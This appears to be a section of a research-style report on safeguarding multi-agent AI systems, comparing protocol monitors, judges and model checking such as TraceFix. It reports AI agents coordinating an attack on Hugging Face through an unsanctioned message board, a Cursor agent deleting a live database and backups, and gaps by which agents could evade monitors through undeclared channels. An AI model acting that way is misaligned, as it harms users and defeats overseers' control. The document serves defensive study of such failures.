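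Developers also compare models by evaluating how agents behave. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal tasks for Codex and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison helps in choosing a model, but it doesn't stop a bad action in any particular run. OpenAI also warns in its system card that a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) limits what such results show about other settings.

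### Channels outside the specification

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI was testing the models at the time, so the failure occurred during an evaluation rather than in a deployed product.

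A protocol monitor that covered only the approved channels would have recorded no events from the message board, so it could have reported every agent as compliant. Scoring the agents' individual replies could have missed the board for the same reason. A judge reading one agent's full run might have noticed messages to the board, but would probably have needed several agents' logs to recognise a coordinated effort.

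To cover channels that nobody thought of, a specification has to forbid every channel it doesn't list. In practice, this means restricting network and file access, because a rule about the order of messages on approved channels doesn't affect other routes. Agents can still send each other unexpected content on the approved channels, so someone has to read those messages too.

### Agents that wait for each other

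*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems, with a dataset of more than 1,600 traces. The modes fall into three groups: problems in how developers specify the system, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. The agents studied are now old, so the frequencies are weak evidence about current ones, but the categories are still useful for comparing specifications. A protocol monitor could probably detect an agent that repeats a finished step or stops too early. It would be less able to detect an agent that ignores another agent's advice or approves a wrong result, because the messages arrive in the right order and only their content is wrong.

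Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, address the failures that do depend on order. Their tool designs a protocol and repairs it before any agent runs:

1. A language model reads the task and lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels between them.
2. The model writes each agent's part in PlusCal, a notation for algorithms that run side by side. Where an agent could decide either way, the program includes both branches.
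3. A model checker, a program that searches a transition system for faults, tries every order of steps and every decision. Limits, such as three waiting messages per channel, keep the search finite.
4. If the checker finds a fault, it returns the exact steps that lead to it, and the language model uses them to revise the protocol.
5. Once the checker finds no more faults, each agent receives its part of the protocol in its prompt. A monitor rejects any message on an undeclared channel or with an undeclared label.

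One fault came up repeatedly. For example, a coordinator stops after receiving three messages from its workers, but a worker whose tool fails tries again and sends an extra message, which no agent is left to receive. Each agent's behaviour is sensible in isolation. Testing would reveal the problem only if a tool failed at the wrong time, whereas the model checker tries that case automatically.

Claude Opus 4.6 designed protocols for 48 tasks, such as producing a survey paper or running a software pipeline. Thirty passed the first check, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, but every final check took less than a minute.

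Xia and colleagues then ran gpt-5-mini agents on the tasks in simulation, with and without tool failures. Each arrangement below had 432 runs. In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in prompts, without the monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
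| A mediator handles every lock and message | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The monitored agents could still deadlock because the monitor checks channels and labels but not the order of steps. A session-type monitor would check the order too.

To measure the value of the repairs, Xia and colleagues compared checked and unchecked protocols on 15 tasks. Checking cut deadlocks and livelocks from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%. When they switched to a weaker model, the two arrangements with enforcement lost about 15 points of average completion, while the other two lost about 33. They attribute this difference to the verified protocol, but the agents without the monitor also had prompts derived from that protocol and still lost at least 30 points, so the difference comes from enforcing the protocol, not just from verifying it.

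Automatic repair can also weaken a protocol. When a check ran out of time, the language model sometimes simplified the retries and branches until the checker could finish. The simplified protocol had no deadlocks but could omit behaviour the task needed.

Scoring would reveal less about the coordinator that stops too soon. A judge that scores each message separately would probably approve all of them. A judge with the combined log could see that the work stalled and perhaps identify the agent that left early, but it can only assess sequences of events that have occurred. But TraceFix doesn't check content, so seven agents could exchange every message correctly and still produce a survey paper full of invented references. The monitor also doesn't restrict the agents' other tools, so two agents that can write to the same file could use it as an undeclared channel.

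### Interrupted transactions and unforeseen steps

The mediator in the TraceFix experiment prevented the most deadlocks but completed little more than half as many runs as the monitor. Xia and colleagues explain that when an ordinary tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator had no alternative route and left the remaining work undone. The runs still met 78.4% of their objectives on average, so many of them stalled near the end.

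Blocking can also strand an airline customer between two bookings, for example when the agent has cancelled flight R and the monitor rejects the purchase of flight S because its fare has risen above the amount the customer approved. A safer order is:

`hold(S). describe(S, price). yes. book(S). cancel(R)`

This order satisfies another safety property:

`always (booked(R) or booked(S))`

Wherever the exchange stops, the customer still has a seat, though they briefly hold two. A monitor that checks each call only against the fare limit would miss the problem with the original order. A designer can find it by asking what happens if the exchange stops after each step, and a model checker can do this automatically. A score for the whole run would reflect the bad outcome and could train an agent to book first. A score for the last response might still be high, since the agent could explain the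 blocked purchase accurately and apologise nicely.

When no ordering of steps makes an action safe, it helps to make the action reversible. A Cursor coding agent, working on a routine task for the software company PocketOS, used an access token for the company's cloud host, Railway. The token was issued for managing domain names but also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the live database and its backups on the same host in about nine seconds. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to the API.

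The delay would have limited the damage even if every monitor and judge had missed the deletion. But a delay works only when the system keeps what it needs to restore the original state. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent testing what it could do in a booking system removed a different member from a waiting list and couldn't restore that person's place. A rule requiring the user's consent wouldn't have protected the other member, who had no part in the exchange. The protocol would have needed a rule against changing other people's bookings.

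Designers can't foresee every step, so an agent also needs a way to handle situations the protocol doesn't cover. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra in Codex can ask the user a question while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions but waits for the user on consequential decisions. This resembles a protocol, except that the model decides what counts as consequential.

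That judgement can be unstable. *DelegationBench* (2026) examines when agents should act and when they should check with the user first. In its example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. Moving a thumbnail to a bin that keeps files for 30 days is reasonable, but permanently deleting it under the same instruction may not be. Presenting the same decision in different but equivalent ways changed how often a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. A good score on one version of a question is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will handle another. Developers can set rules in advance for familiar tools, such as allowing the bin but requiring approval for permanent deletion, while asking is the safer default for unfamiliar ones.

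Agents that ask too many questions are less useful. Mittal and colleagues counted 81 complaints about needless questions and 276 about agents that took consequential steps without asking, but users may be more likely to post about the second kind. The most common complaint, with 1,017 instances, was that agents kept running without making progress. One Cursor user reported that an agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A judge scoring each apology separately might have rated them all as polite and missed the repetition. A limit on the number of steps would have ended the run, though it would also cut off some slow but useful work.

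### Dividing the work between protocols and scores

These cases suggest using enforced protocols mainly for actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions, payments and cancellations. The program should store approvals outside the prompt and record who gave them. Where several agents share work, a developer can check the order of messages before deployment. Input-output tests suit parts of the system with a definite right answer, such as a login check. Scoring whole runs is better for finding omissions and false reports, and scoring single responses can cover tone and clarity.

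Whole-run scores can also lead to better protocols. If a judge keeps finding runs in which a customer lost one flight before getting another, the airline can add the rule that a customer must always have a seat. Relying on users to notice such problems would be risky, because in a survey of 73 experienced users by Mittal and colleagues, the failures participants rated most serious were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

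The main objection is that a combined system combines the errors of its parts. Suppose a monitor and a judge each miss 10% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of harmless actions, and that their errors are independent. There are two simple ways to combine them:

| Rule for blocking | Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either one flags the action | 1% | 9.75% |
| Both flag the action | 19% | 0.25% |

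Each rule reduces one kind of error and roughly doubles the other. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If a program labels "yes, but not that one" as consent and passes only the label to the judge, the monitor and the judge both miss the violation. Red Hat acknowledges that a judge and the agent it assesses may share failure modes. In AgentTrust, a language model decides whether each tool fits the agent's declared skills, so the check on the trace also partly depends on a judge. Since one undeclared tool call reduces the agent's whole trust score to zero, a single mistake by that model could disqualify a sound agent.

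Giving the two checks different powers makes the objection less serious. The monitor can block a short list of irreversible actions, while the judge reads the customer's original words and refers suspicious runs to a person. A false alarm from the judge then takes up some of a reviewer's time but doesn't leave a customer without a flight. The reviewer can also make errors, because approval can become automatic, as Wang and colleagues warn. An airline could measure the remaining risk by planting known violations in test runs and counting how many get past the monitor, the judge and the reviewer.
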